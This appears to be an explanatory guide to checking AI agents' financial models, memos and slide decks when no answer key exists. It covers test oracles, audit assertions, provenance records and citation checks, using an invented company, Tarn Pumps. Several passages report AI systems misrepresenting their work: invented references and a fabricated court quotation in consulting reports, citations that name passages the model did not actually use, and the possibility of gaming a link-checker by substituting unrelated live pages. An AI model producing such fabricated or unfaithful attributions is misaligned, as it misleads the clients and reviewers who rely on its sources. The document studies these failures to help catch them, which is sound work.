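# Checking AI agents' financial models, memos, diligence reports and slide decks when there is no answer key

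## What can be checked when there is no answer key

A financial model is a spreadsheet that sets out a company's past accounts, projects them several years forward under stated assumptions and usually uses the projection to estimate the company's value. Analysts also write investment memos, which argue for or against buying; diligence reports, which record what a prospective buyer found when examining the company; and slide decks, which present the case to the decision-makers. AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter) now produce the same kinds of document. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 24 agents on 196 tasks, each requiring a complete valuation workbook and a short memo, with a limit of half an hour per task. In benchmarks the paper cites, human experts needed 8 to 16 hours to build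 one model.

Whoever receives the workbook has to decide whether to rely on it, even though there is no answer key for much of its content. Some of the content can still be tested definitively. Whether a statement can be tested this way depends on what kind of statement it is, so a checker has to sort the statements before running any checks.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any source that settles whether an output is correct. Code often has one, such as a compiler, which rejects programs that break the language's rules, or a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Both are deterministic oracles, meaning they give the same definite verdict every time. An agent that writes code can run them, look at the failures and try again without waiting for a person.

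Even software testers often have no automatic way to tell whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications up to 2012 on "test oracles", the methods used to make that judgment, and traced the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In 317 of the publications, the oracle was a formal specification of what the program should do. Another 245 derived one from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and 76 relied on faults that are obvious without any specification, such as a crash. The remaining 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle, and mostly tried to reduce the work of human checking. According to the survey, most industrial testers have neither a specification nor an automated substitute and check the output by hand.

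Financial work has rough counterparts to all of these. Accounting rules serve as a partial specification, a company's published reports provide material for deriving an oracle, and a division error in a cell is the spreadsheet equivalent of a crash. But finance has no oracle for the number the client wants. Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), quoted by Barr and colleagues, describes programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". A valuation fits this description closely, since an analyst estimates what a company is worth because nobody has the figure. The share price can't serve as an answer key, because the valuation is usually meant to test whether that price is right. The company's later results arrive years too late and would not show whether the forecast was reasonable when the analyst made it. A diligence report has a related problem, because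 nobody has a full list of hidden liabilities to check it against.

One remedy from that period is the pseudo-oracle, which Barr and colleagues credit to Davis and Weyuker. A pseudo-oracle is a second program, written independently to do the same job as the first, and the tester compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two teams can make the same mistake.

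### Tarn Pumps and the terms of valuation

The examples that follow use an invented company, Tarn Pumps, which sells pumps through its Equipment segment and maintains them through its Service segment. Its revenue was $380.0 million in fiscal year 2024 (FY2024) and $412.0 million in FY2025. Equipment brought in $262.0 million of the FY2025 revenue and Service brought in $150.0 million. Operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax, was $49.4 million in FY2025. An investment firm has asked an agent for a workbook containing a financial model, a memo that recommends for or against buying the company, and a deck for the committee that will decide.

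The workbook is based on three financial statements. The income statement covers a period and runs from revenue down to profit. The balance sheet shows what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what is left for the owners (equity) on one date. The cash flow statement explains how the company's cash changed over the period. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must equal the cash on the balance sheet.

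Companies listed in the United States publish these statements in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, annually on Form 10-K and quarterly on Form 10-Q. For a company like Tarn Pumps, those filings are the main documents for checking any figure about the past.

To value a business from its financial statements, an analyst usually runs a discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis, forecasting the cash the business will generate each year and reducing each amount to account for delay and risk. Cash of CF arriving in t years is worth CF / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors would require for bearing that risk. The value of the business is the sum of these amounts, and small changes in r can change it substantially. If a business will generate $30 million next year and 3% more each year after that, forever, the sum simplifies to 30 / (r − 0.03)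 million dollars, which is $500 million at a discount rate of 9% and about $429 million at 10%. A competent analyst might defend either rate, even though the second gives a value about one-seventh lower.

### What a partial check proves

Weyuker also observed that testers can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a site on software testing, illustrates this with a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72, which must be wrong because cosines always lie between −1 and 1. Such a test is only a partial check, since an output can pass it and still be wrong.

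Suppose the Tarn Pumps workbook shows Equipment at 262.0, Service at 150.0 and total revenue at 421.0. The segments do not add up to the total, so the checker can tell without opening a filing that at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Now suppose the workbook shows 252.0, 160.0 and 412.0, and both segment figures are wrong. They still add up to the total, so this check would miss the errors.

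Barr and colleagues define two properties that explain why failing a check can prove an output wrong when passing it doesn't prove the output right. Let D(a) mean that the check passes output a, and let G(a) mean that a is in fact right. (G is the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that never errs and that, they note, nobody can have except in trivial cases.) A check is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so everything it passes is right. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so it passes everything that is right. The segment sum is complete, since correct segments add up, but it is not sound. Completeness is equivalent to "not D(a) ⇒ not G(a)", so an output that fails a complete check must be wrong. A pass would prove correctness only if the check were sound. Further checks reduce the errors that can go undetected, but a wrong answer can still pass them all.

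In practice, even the completeness is approximate. If the exact segment figures were 262.04 and 150.04, a correct filing would show them as 262.0 and 150.0 and the total as 412.1, so a strict sum test would fail a correct page. Allowing a difference of 0.1 prevents this false alarm, but the test then misses real errors of that size. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every practical oracle as a fallible aid because it can make both kinds of mistake, passing faulty work or flagging correct work.

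### Mechanical properties, source-bound claims and judgement

How much an oracle can check depends on what a statement is about. It helps to divide a document into claims, which are single statements that a checker can test separately, and to sort them into three kinds.

Code can reliably check a deliverable's mechanical properties without any outside document. These include whether the balance sheet balances, whether closing cash matches between two statements, and whether forecast cells contain live formulas instead of typed-in numbers. Passing these checks doesn't show that the numbers are right, since a balance sheet can balance and still be full of errors.

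Source-bound claims are right if a document supports them, as when a memo's revenue figure matches the one in the 10-K. Checking them requires a third verdict besides right and wrong, for cases where the evidence is insufficient. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for financial agents that accepts a claim only when every applicable check passes, rejects it when a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains for lack of evidence. Abstaining is the right response when the relevant filing is missing, because its absence does not show that a number is wrong. Guan and colleagues point out that a calculation using revenue from the wrong reporting period will run without error and still give a wrong answer. Re-running the arithmetic, as if the claim were mechanical, would not catch this mistake.

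Growth forecasts, discount rates and the recommendation itself are judgements that no filing or rule settles. Professional analysts differ so widely on them that in the study by Lu and colleagues, analysts' models of the same company, graded against one another, earned a median score of 0.33. A checker can still reject a judgement that rests on a false figure or contradicts another part of the same document. It can also compare an assumption with the range professionals use, or check whether the stated reasons are relevant to it, but neither check can confirm the judgement the way a filing can confirm a revenue figure. The remaining judgements go to a person, whom Barr and colleagues describe as the final source of information about whether an output is correct when no other source is available.

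Errors in arithmetic, signs and accounting identities are the easiest to check for automatically, but they may be a small share of the total. Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. They attributed 2 to these errors and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. The proportions are rough, because a language model assigned each label in a single call and no person validated the labels. The answers were also to questions about companies' accounts, and an agent that builds a whole workbook has many more opportunities to break a formula.

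Five statements from the Tarn Pumps deliverables show how the sorting works, and where it needs care.

| Statement | Found in | Kind | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets equal liabilities plus equity in every forecast year | Workbook | Mechanical | Accept or reject |
| Operating income was $49.4 million in FY2025 | Memo | Source-bound | Accept, reject, or abstain if the 10-K is missing |
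| Revenue grew 8.4% in FY2025 | Deck | Source-bound, with a mechanical step | Accept, reject or abstain |
| Revenue will grow 7% a year until FY2030 | Workbook | Judgement | Reject if it contradicts the rest of the model; otherwise abstain and refer to a person |
| Service, at 36% of revenue, will protect the company in a downturn | Memo | A source-bound figure inside a judgement | One verdict for each part |

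The 8.4% growth rate may not appear in any filing, so the checker has to find both revenues and calculate it: (412.0 − 380.0) / 380.0 = 0.084. An agent that divided by 412.0 instead would have reported 7.8%, and one that used the wrong year's revenue would have reported a wrong rate even if its arithmetic was correct.

The last statement is the one a checker is most likely to wrongly accept. Service did bring in 36% of revenue (150.0 / 412.0), so a checker who treats the sentence as one claim will find the number in the filing and may accept the whole sentence. But the number is not evidence that customers keep paying for maintenance in a recession. Splitting the sentence into two claims lets the checker accept the figure and leave the prediction open.

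### How auditors divide the question

Auditors faced this problem long before software testers named it. No auditor has a correct set of accounts to hold against the client's. The profession's answer was to stop asking whether a statement is right as a whole and to ask several narrower questions, which it calls assertions, each of which evidence can bear on separately. The international standard on identifying risks of misstatement, *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, lists six for the transactions and events of a period:

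- Occurrence: the recorded transactions happened, and they belong to this company.
- Completeness: the records and disclosures leave out nothing that belongs in them.
- Accuracy: the amounts and other data are right.
- Cut-off: each transaction sits in the correct accounting period.
- Classification: each transaction sits in the proper account.
- Presentation: the statements group items sensibly and describe them clearly, as the accounting rules require.

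For balances at the end of a period, existence and "rights and obligations" (the company controls the assets and owes the debts) replace occurrence and cut-off on the list, and accuracy expands to include valuation.

The division matters because evidence for one assertion can be irrelevant to another. A signed delivery note dated a week before the year-end is good evidence that Tarn Pumps made a sale and made it in FY2025, but it doesn't show whether the sale belongs under Equipment or Service.

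A companion standard, ISA 500, covers audit evidence. The Australian edition of ISA 315, in the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, refers auditors to the local equivalent of ISA 500 for the types of audit procedure and for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The Indian wording, in *Conforming Amendments to Other Standards arising from SA 315 (Revised)* (2023), counts as audit evidence both the information that supports management's assertions and any that contradicts them. An auditor who collects only supporting documents has therefore not done enough, and neither has a checker who stops searching a filing once the agent's number turns up. The IAASB is revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text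 for the last quarter of 2027.

The audit assertions apply fairly well to agents' work. Guan and colleagues derived their error categories from agents' mistakes and found that the categories mirrored what auditors test. One agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, a mistake similar to what auditors call a cut-off error. The verdicts differ in meaning, however, because an auditor checks the accounts against invoices, contracts and bank records, while someone checking a memo normally takes the audited filing as given. "Accept" therefore means that the memo agrees with the filing, including any errors in it.

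Completeness is hard to check because an omission leaves no claim to test. A checker who goes through a memo claim by claim will never find the lawsuit that the memo left out. The checker has to start from the filing and look for what is missing from the memo, which requires deciding beforehand what the memo had to contain. Guan and colleagues could count a missing item as a violation because each question in their data specified what a full answer required. An instruction to write a memo on Tarn Pumps specifies very little unless whoever sets the task first writes down the required contents.

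## Setting up the task so that every figure and claim can be traced

Much of what a checker can do with a finished workbook depends on choices made before the agent started. An agent with open web access may have read a page that has since changed. If nobody asked for formulas, the agent may return a forecast made of typed numbers, with no sign of where the 7% growth rate came from. Reviewers can sometimes reconstruct these things later, but doing so is slow and involves some guessing. It takes less work to write a task contract first, which specifies what the agent receives, what it must return and what must accompany each figure.

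For the Tarn Pumps job, the contract would settle six matters.

| Fixed before the start | Later check that depends on it |
|---|---|
| A frozen, hashed source bundle | Open the same documents the agent read, and abstain when one is missing |
| An as-of date | Flag any input or source with a later date |
| Written house standards | Compare signs, units and layout with a stated rule |
| A required output structure | Find each statement and total with code, and notice a missing part |
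| Live formulas | Change an input and see which results move |
| A source pointer for every figure and key assumption | Compare the number and its meaning with the cited passage |

The source bundle is the fixed set of documents that the agent writes from and the reviewer checks against. A hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, shows whether the set has changed, because even a one-character edit produces a different string. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) audited the numbers in agents' answers about company filings, using a frozen copy of 2,163 documents from the SEC's public database. Companies amend their filings, so *NumTrace* treats the saved copy, not a fresh download, as the reference. A hash of the ordered document list identifies that copy, and the loading program checks the hash. A firm borrowing the idea should also hash each document, because a hash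 of file names alone would miss an edited filing.

The as-of date is the last day whose information the agent may use. If it is 31 March 2026, the agent may not use an April press release about Tarn Pumps. Setting this date doesn't stop a model from recalling something it saw in training. Zhu and colleagues concede that a model in their tests might know a number without having read the filing, and that checking the cited source reduces this risk but does not remove it.

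House standards cover the conventions on which competent people differ. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, note that public modelling codes agree on principles but leave open details such as whether costs appear as negative numbers. They gave every agent a short file written like a firm's internal guidelines, but did not share the grading criteria. A program that adds up an income statement will report a false error if it expects costs to have the opposite sign.

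### The contract in GAUGE

GAUGE, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from professional valuation workbooks, is a detailed example of a contract for the whole job. The agent receives three years of audited accounts, the share price and share count on the as-of date, and management's guidance where the company published any. Lu and colleagues deliberately left out brokers' forecasts because the benchmark grades forecasts. A client has less reason to withhold them but should still decide in advance whether to provide them, because an agent that has read a broker's estimate can't offer an independent one.

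The agent returns three files. The workbook has eleven named sheets: a cover, the assumptions, a revenue build, the three financial statements, a debt schedule, the discount rate calculation, the DCF, a sensitivity grid and a page of self-checks. It covers five forecast years, and every forecast cell must be a live formula that refers to the assumptions sheet. The agent may not paste in a number it computed in Python, even a correct one, because that number won't change when an analyst changes an assumption.

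The short memo must contain three to five falsifiable, quantified claims, tie the main risks to drivers in the model and repeat the workbook's headline figures. "Service revenue will not fall below $150 million in FY2026" qualifies as a claim because next year's filing could prove it wrong, while "Service will protect the company in a downturn" is too vague to qualify.

The third file lists every key assumption in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each entry has a name, a value and a source. The source must be a pointer that a program can follow, either a cell address or the input row the value came from. But an agent could give the source of its 7% growth rate as `Assumptions!B7`, the cell where it typed 7%. That pointer is valid, but it doesn't show a reviewer why the agent chose 7%. A stricter contract would require each chain of pointers to end either in the source bundle or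 in a cell that the agent has marked as a judgement, with its reason beside it.

Lu and colleagues also found that requiring complete sourcing can be too strict. Their prompt required every number in the memo to appear in the assumptions file. At first they enforced this literally, and 77% of runs failed the check because memos are full of rounded outputs and per-share sensitivities that are not assumptions. They narrowed the check to whether the citations exist and used a separate criterion to test whether the memo agrees with the model. The Tarn Pumps contract could avoid the problem by having the agent label each memo figure as copied from the bundle, computed in the workbook or assumed.

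The benchmark's own inputs can be traced in a similar way. A program extracted the historical figures from the professional workbooks, recorded the sheet, row and label for every number, and confirmed that assets equalled liabilities plus equity before releasing a task. Of 200 candidate tasks, 196 fitted one of five expected layouts. The researchers logged the other four as abstentions and did not fill in the missing values. Agents received the inputs as a list of cell addresses and values. In the Accenture task, for instance, cell D2 of the historical income statement held 2025 revenue, so an agent could cite that cell.

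### A provenance record, field by field

A provenance record includes a pointer to a place in a document, along with what the number there refers to and how the agent got from it to the sentence in the memo. Zhu and colleagues keep five fields for every numerical claim.

The source is an exact span, meaning a document and the character positions where the passage starts and ends. A binding is what a number refers to, and it has five parts: entity, concept (such as revenue or operating income), period, unit and scope (such as the whole company or a single fund in a group). The stated binding is the agent's version, including the scale it applied to the printed number. The reference binding gives the same five parts for the number actually printed in that span. For figures in financial statements, Zhu and colleagues take the reference binding from XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies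 attach to numbers in their filings.

The derivation is either one copied input or a formula over several inputs, each with its own span. The agents in the benchmark worked in four logged stages: they retrieved passages, extracted the lines they needed, calculated, and wrote a short report. If a claim fails, the last field records the first stage whose output disagrees with the reference answer.

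For the revenue figure in the Tarn Pumps memo, with an invented file name and positions, the record would look like this:

| Field | Entry for 412.0 |
|---|---|
| Source | `tarn-10k-fy2025`, characters 18204 to 18249: "Total revenue \| FY2025: 412.0 \| FY2024: 380.0" |
| Stated binding | Tarn Pumps; revenue; FY2025; US dollars, printed number × 1,000,000; whole company |
| Reference binding | Tarn Pumps; revenue; FY2025; US dollars, in millions; whole company |
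| Derivation | Reported: one copied input |
| First stage with an error | None |

Suppose the agent had reported 380.0 as FY2025 revenue. The span would be the same and the digits would match the filing, but the reference period would be FY2024. If the extraction log already paired 380.0 with FY2025, the error first appears at extraction; if the log had the right year and only the memo had the wrong one, it first appears in the writing. Zhu and colleagues call this label a heuristic because an error may first appear at a stage that didn't cause it.

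The record for a computed figure also needs the inputs and the formula. In one record from the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 put ExxonMobil's total debt at $41.71 billion. The record lists the two inputs in millions of dollars (4,955 and 36,755), the table row each came from and the formula a + b, so a reviewer can redo the sum without searching the filing. The 8.4% growth rate in the Tarn Pumps deck would need the same kind of record, with both years' revenue as inputs.

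Someone or something other than the agent has to supply the reference binding. If the agent fills in both bindings, they will agree whatever the filing shows, and the record won't reveal the most common fault in Zhu and colleagues' tests, a correctly copied number with the wrong meaning. A forecast has no reference binding, so its record contains only a source, a stated binding and a derivation, which are still enough to show a reviewer what the forecast is based on.

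These fields don't record who did the work. PROV, a standard vocabulary published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, covers that part of the history. It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as the 10-K or a single cell. An activity, such as an extraction run, uses entities or generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility. Named relations connect them. The cell holding 412.0 "was derived from" the 10-K and "was generated by" the extraction run. The run "was associated with" the AI agent, which "acted on behalf of" an analyst at the investment firm.

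PROV's core terms do not cover fiscal periods or accounting concepts, so PROV cannot replace the five fields. It is more useful for questions that come up months later, such as which model version produced the figure or who later overwrote the cell. The records needed for such a history are easy to keep. For every run, Lu and colleagues archive the prompt, the transcript, all three output files and an independently recalculated copy of the workbook.

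### Citing during the work and citing afterwards

An agent can record the source of each figure when it reads it, or it can finish the memo and then look for passages to cite. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, using a small open model for nearly all the methods. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the more elaborate method of citing afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for the corresponding method of citing while writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but found 27% of the expected citations, while citing afterwards scored 75% and found 74%. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

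That advice makes sense if the aim is to give readers as many relevant sources as possible. Provenance is about whether the agent used those sources, which the study did not measure. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the statement causally depended on the passage. A model can give an answer learned in training and then cite any passage that contains it.

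Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using an experiment that Wallat and colleagues had devised. A model answered questions from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences onto the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the originally cited passage in place, and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% of the time on a set that used web text. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

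Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. All four models have only about seven billion parameters, and the experiment used a single prompt, so the rates may not hold for current systems. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages is arguably obeying when it cites the doctored one, since the words do appear there.

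The models in this experiment cited as they wrote, so a citation marker that a model produces along with its sentence is not a reliable record of what it used either. Software that logs each passage when the agent opens it provides a more reliable record. In the pipeline that Zhu and colleagues used, the model quotes each line it needs at the extraction stage, and the final report cites those quotations by number. The model can still cite the wrong number, but the reviewer has a list of what it extracted. *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite, also describes an after-the-fact method in which researchers use the model's internal signals to trace a finished answer back to its sources. This takes more computation and requires access that most customers of a commercial model don't have.

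Dependence on a source is easier to check in a workbook than in prose. If a forecast cell contains a formula that refers to the revenue cell, it depends on that cell in the causal sense that Wallat and colleagues mean, and anyone can confirm this by changing the revenue and seeing the forecast change. A typed number can't be tested this way, even if a comment names its source.

If a reviewer only wants to know whether the 10-K supports the 412.0, a citation found afterwards works as well as one recorded during the work, provided it leads to the right row. The difference between the two matters more when the number is wrong. A search for supporting passages favours those that agree with the memo, so it can hide that the agent took its figure from memory or from an outdated press release. It seems sensible to record sources during the work, use a later search only to fill gaps, and label the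 citations added that way.

### What current citation features record

Model providers now return citations that software can read, but the detail varies. Anthropic's interface returns the cited text along with its location, given as character positions for plain text, page numbers for PDFs and block numbers for material the developer has already divided into blocks. According to Anthropic, the feature points only to documents and locations that the developer supplied. This would rule out invented sources, but a real passage can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

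Developers have to convert Excel, CSV and Word files to plain text before the model can cite them. A prompt that asks only for JSON, the format of GAUGE's assumptions file, may produce few or no citations. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field, then using code to convert the lines to JSON. The code should also check that every field has a value and a citation, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee either.

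A file citation from OpenAI identifies the file and where the citation belongs in the answer, but not the position inside the file, so a reviewer checking a figure from a 200-page 10-K still has to find the row. Google's interface links a stretch of the answer to one or more retrieved chunks of text, with a confidence score for each. It counts positions in bytes, and a euro sign takes three bytes in UTF-8, so code that treats the positions as character counts will mark the wrong words. None of these citation formats has fields for period, unit or accounting concept, so whoever builds the system has to add them.

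### How the trail breaks

Ordinary spreadsheet editing can break the link between a figure and its source. Pasting a cell as a value keeps the 412.0 but discards the formula that led back to its source. Inserting a row can cause a less visible error. Excel adjusts formulas that refer to the cells it moves, but not an address stored as text in a separate assumptions file, so a pointer that used to lead to cost of sales may now lead to revenue, the row that stood above it. A check that only tests whether pointers resolve will miss the error. Storing the row's label next to the address, as GAUGE's extractor does, lets a program detect the mismatch. Copying can also make documentation unreliable. Lu and colleagues found copy-and-paste leftovers in 546 of the 1,001 explanatory files that came with their professional workbooks, and used those files only as a source of labels.

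Converting a PDF to text can separate a number from its row label, its column heading or the words "in millions" at the top of the table. Zhu and colleagues write out each table cell with its row label and column header, and keep each table in one piece. Units can still be misread in the quarterly reports where investment managers list their holdings. Managers gave values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on, so a figure without its filing date could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Scanned pages are a bigger problem, because Anthropic's citation feature can't cite a PDF without extractable text.

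Filings and plan documents also go out of date. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one agent gave a limit in a Coca-Cola deferred-pay plan as 100% and accurately cited the plan document. But a later version had replaced that document, and the company's filing for the year in question put the limit at 95%. The bundle's index should therefore show each document's filing date and whether a later document has replaced it. Code can't simply use the newest file, because while a restatement of an investment manager's holdings report replaces the earlier rows, an amendment for new holdings adds to them.

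Links to live pages and data services can break or lead to changed content. Lu and colleagues could not verify web addresses offline, and they report that brokers' own models contain error cells left by links to data terminals. If the agent needs a web page, the system should save a copy when the agent reads it, record the time, and add the copy and its hash to the bundle. The memo should cite the saved copy and give the address only for reference, since the page may have changed by the time a reviewer opens it.

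## Checking citations

Once the sources are saved and each claim has a pointer beside it, a reviewer can start checking the citations. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong with a citation. It helps to ask them in order, because the early ones take seconds and a failure there usually makes the later ones pointless. For example, if a study does not exist, a reviewer cannot judge whether it supports the claim.

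| Question | What settles it | How the Tarn Pumps memo might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Lookup | It cites an industry study that nobody wrote |
| Do author, title, date and identifier agree? | Lookup, plus some reading when titles differ slightly | It gives the right title with another company's filing number |
| Does the link open the cited work? | Lookup, plus a glance at the page | The link leads to a publisher's home page |
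| Is the quotation verbatim? | Text search | It credits the chief executive with a sentence she never said |
| Does the passage support the whole claim? | Reading | A source about European contracts backs a claim about all contracts |
| Is the source authoritative, current and independent? | Reading, plus a lookup for dates | It takes Tarn's revenue from a blog |

Much of the published evidence on how these checks fail in professional work comes from consulting firms' reports, and most of the counts come from GPTZero. Its 2026 series of investigations, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, includes instalments on KPMG, EY Canada and PwC Middle East. GPTZero sells the detection software it used, so it gains from finding faults. However, its staff also checked the references by hand, and the Financial Times said it had verified the PwC findings, in an article reprinted in The Irish Times. GPTZero found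 the reports by scanning consulting firms' publications for suspicious references, so the cases show how citations fail but not how often.

### Whether the work exists and its details agree

The Australian government paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the 2025 report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of. Shmatko, Esau and Cui, in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, list 20 of the report's 141 citations as probable inventions, though they also give the number as 19. The 20 citations name only 13 works, because Deloitte cited one imaginary book six times and one imaginary speech three times. Each citation of the book gave a different page range, so a precise page number is not evidence that anyone opened the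 source. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, which Shmatko and colleagues put at A$98,000.

A nearly C$1.6 million Deloitte report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador failed at the same step. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found citations to invented papers under the names of real researchers. One paper listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte had used some of the invented papers in cost-effectiveness analyses. The firm said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and that the corrections did not affect its findings. Deloitte Australia said much the same about its own findings. If both are right, the findings never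 depended on those papers, which is a reason to doubt the remaining citations too.

Looking up a reference can catch inventions like these, but only in the right catalogue, because a general web search also turns up copies of the mistake. GPTZero's tool passed one garbled Deloitte reference because it found the reference in a government document analysing Deloitte's faulty citations. EY Canada cited a nonexistent McKinsey report on loyalty programmes, which GPTZero traced to the source list of a blog post published six months earlier. Anyone who searched for the title could have found the blog post and taken it as confirmation that the report existed.

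It is safer to check a citation where the publisher or a registry would list the work. That is the SEC's database for a 10-K and an index such as Crossref for an academic paper. An Accenture report on AI in Africa cited the "East African Journal of Digital Development", which has no entry in Crossref or in OpenAlex, a similar index, according to Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*. GPTZero rejected 15 of the report's 89 sources. Accenture blamed human error, and GPTZero said its analysis doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. A client can reject a source that doesn't exist without knowing whether AI wrote the report.

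Failing to find a cited work doesn't always prove that someone invented it. Two of Deloitte's Australian references carried the note "copy on file with author", and GPTZero's tool classed one as uncertain and the other as not found online. Many documents in diligence work are private, so the checker should look for them in the index of the source bundle. If a cited contract is missing from the bundle, the checker should abstain and ask for it.

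After finding the cited work, the reviewer compares its details with the citation. KPMG's 2025 report on AI and customer experience had 45 citations, and GPTZero counted only five that accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 matched a real source but had a reworded title or other altered details, and 12 were too vague to match with anything. Even among the five it counted as accurate, GPTZero noted a wrong author in one and a wrong year in two others. The references had no links or identifiers, so GPTZero had to guess which source KPMG meant.

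An exact identifier makes clear which source is being cited, provided that someone checks it against the citation's other details. In its Australian report, Deloitte gave a real court case the reference number of an unrelated immigration case. GPTZero's tool passed the citation, presumably because the case and the number both exist. This check is easy to automate for company filings because the SEC gives each filing its own accession number, and code can confirm that the number belongs to the right company, form and year.

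### Links and quotations

A script can test a link by requesting the page and reading the status code, where 200 means success and 404 means that the server has no such page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran this test on links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had produced for 100 research questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links did not open. The total is 53,090 links in the abstract, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

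Rao and colleagues then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive held a copy, the page had existed and later gone offline. If it held none, they classed the link as invented. The invented share ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the systems. Two of the systems were deep-research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long cited reports. Their combined rate was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that answered with a single search. The two agents differed widely, with a rate of 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

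The archive test is useful because dead links and invented links need different repairs. A page that has gone offline may survive as an archived copy, while a claim with an invented link needs a new source or has to be removed. But the archive has never copied many real pages, so a link missing from it is only probably invented. Some sites also block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues used an ordinary browser to open 600 links that their checker couldn't classify, 89% turned out to be live or merely blocked.

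Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. These rates only measure whether a page opens, so a model could improve its rate by replacing a dead link with a live one unrelated to the claim.

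A link can return a successful status code and still open the wrong page. EY Canada's link to a Gartner document opened Gartner's main site, and its link to a TechCrunch article opened a list of everything on the site tagged "loyalty-program". Code can catch many of these errors by comparing the page's title with the title in the citation, and it can send titles that nearly match to a person for review. A saved copy in the source bundle avoids the problem.

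A program checks each quotation by searching the saved source for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, hyphens and quotation marks. Deloitte's Australian report would have failed this test. It contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to the Associated Press article *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, published by Castanet. Rudge considered this worse than the invented papers, because the government relied on the report for its account of the law.

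A quotation can pass the search and still misrepresent its source. Suppose Tarn's chief executive wrote, "We do not expect service margins to fall." An agent could write in a memo that management "expect service margins to fall", and the search would find that exact phrase. The reviewer should therefore see the whole sentence, and preferably the sentences before and after it. There is little data on how often models invent quotations. Rao and colleagues documented examples but left measuring the frequency to a separate study.

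### Whether the passage supports the whole claim

To check whether a source supports a claim, a reviewer has to read the claim and the cited passage and compare their meanings, which no lookup can do. GPTZero's staff did this for the 33 KPMG citations they could match with a source. Their verdicts on support had little relation to their earlier verdicts on the references.

| Condition of the KPMG reference | Full support | Partial support | No support | Not judged |
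|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to match (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A reviewer who checked only the references would have kept four citations that did not fully support their claims and thrown out 11 that did. The numbers are small, and GPTZero did not check every claim in the report, but both kinds of mistake are clearly possible. A garbled reference should be sent back for correction, and the claim still needs to be checked separately.

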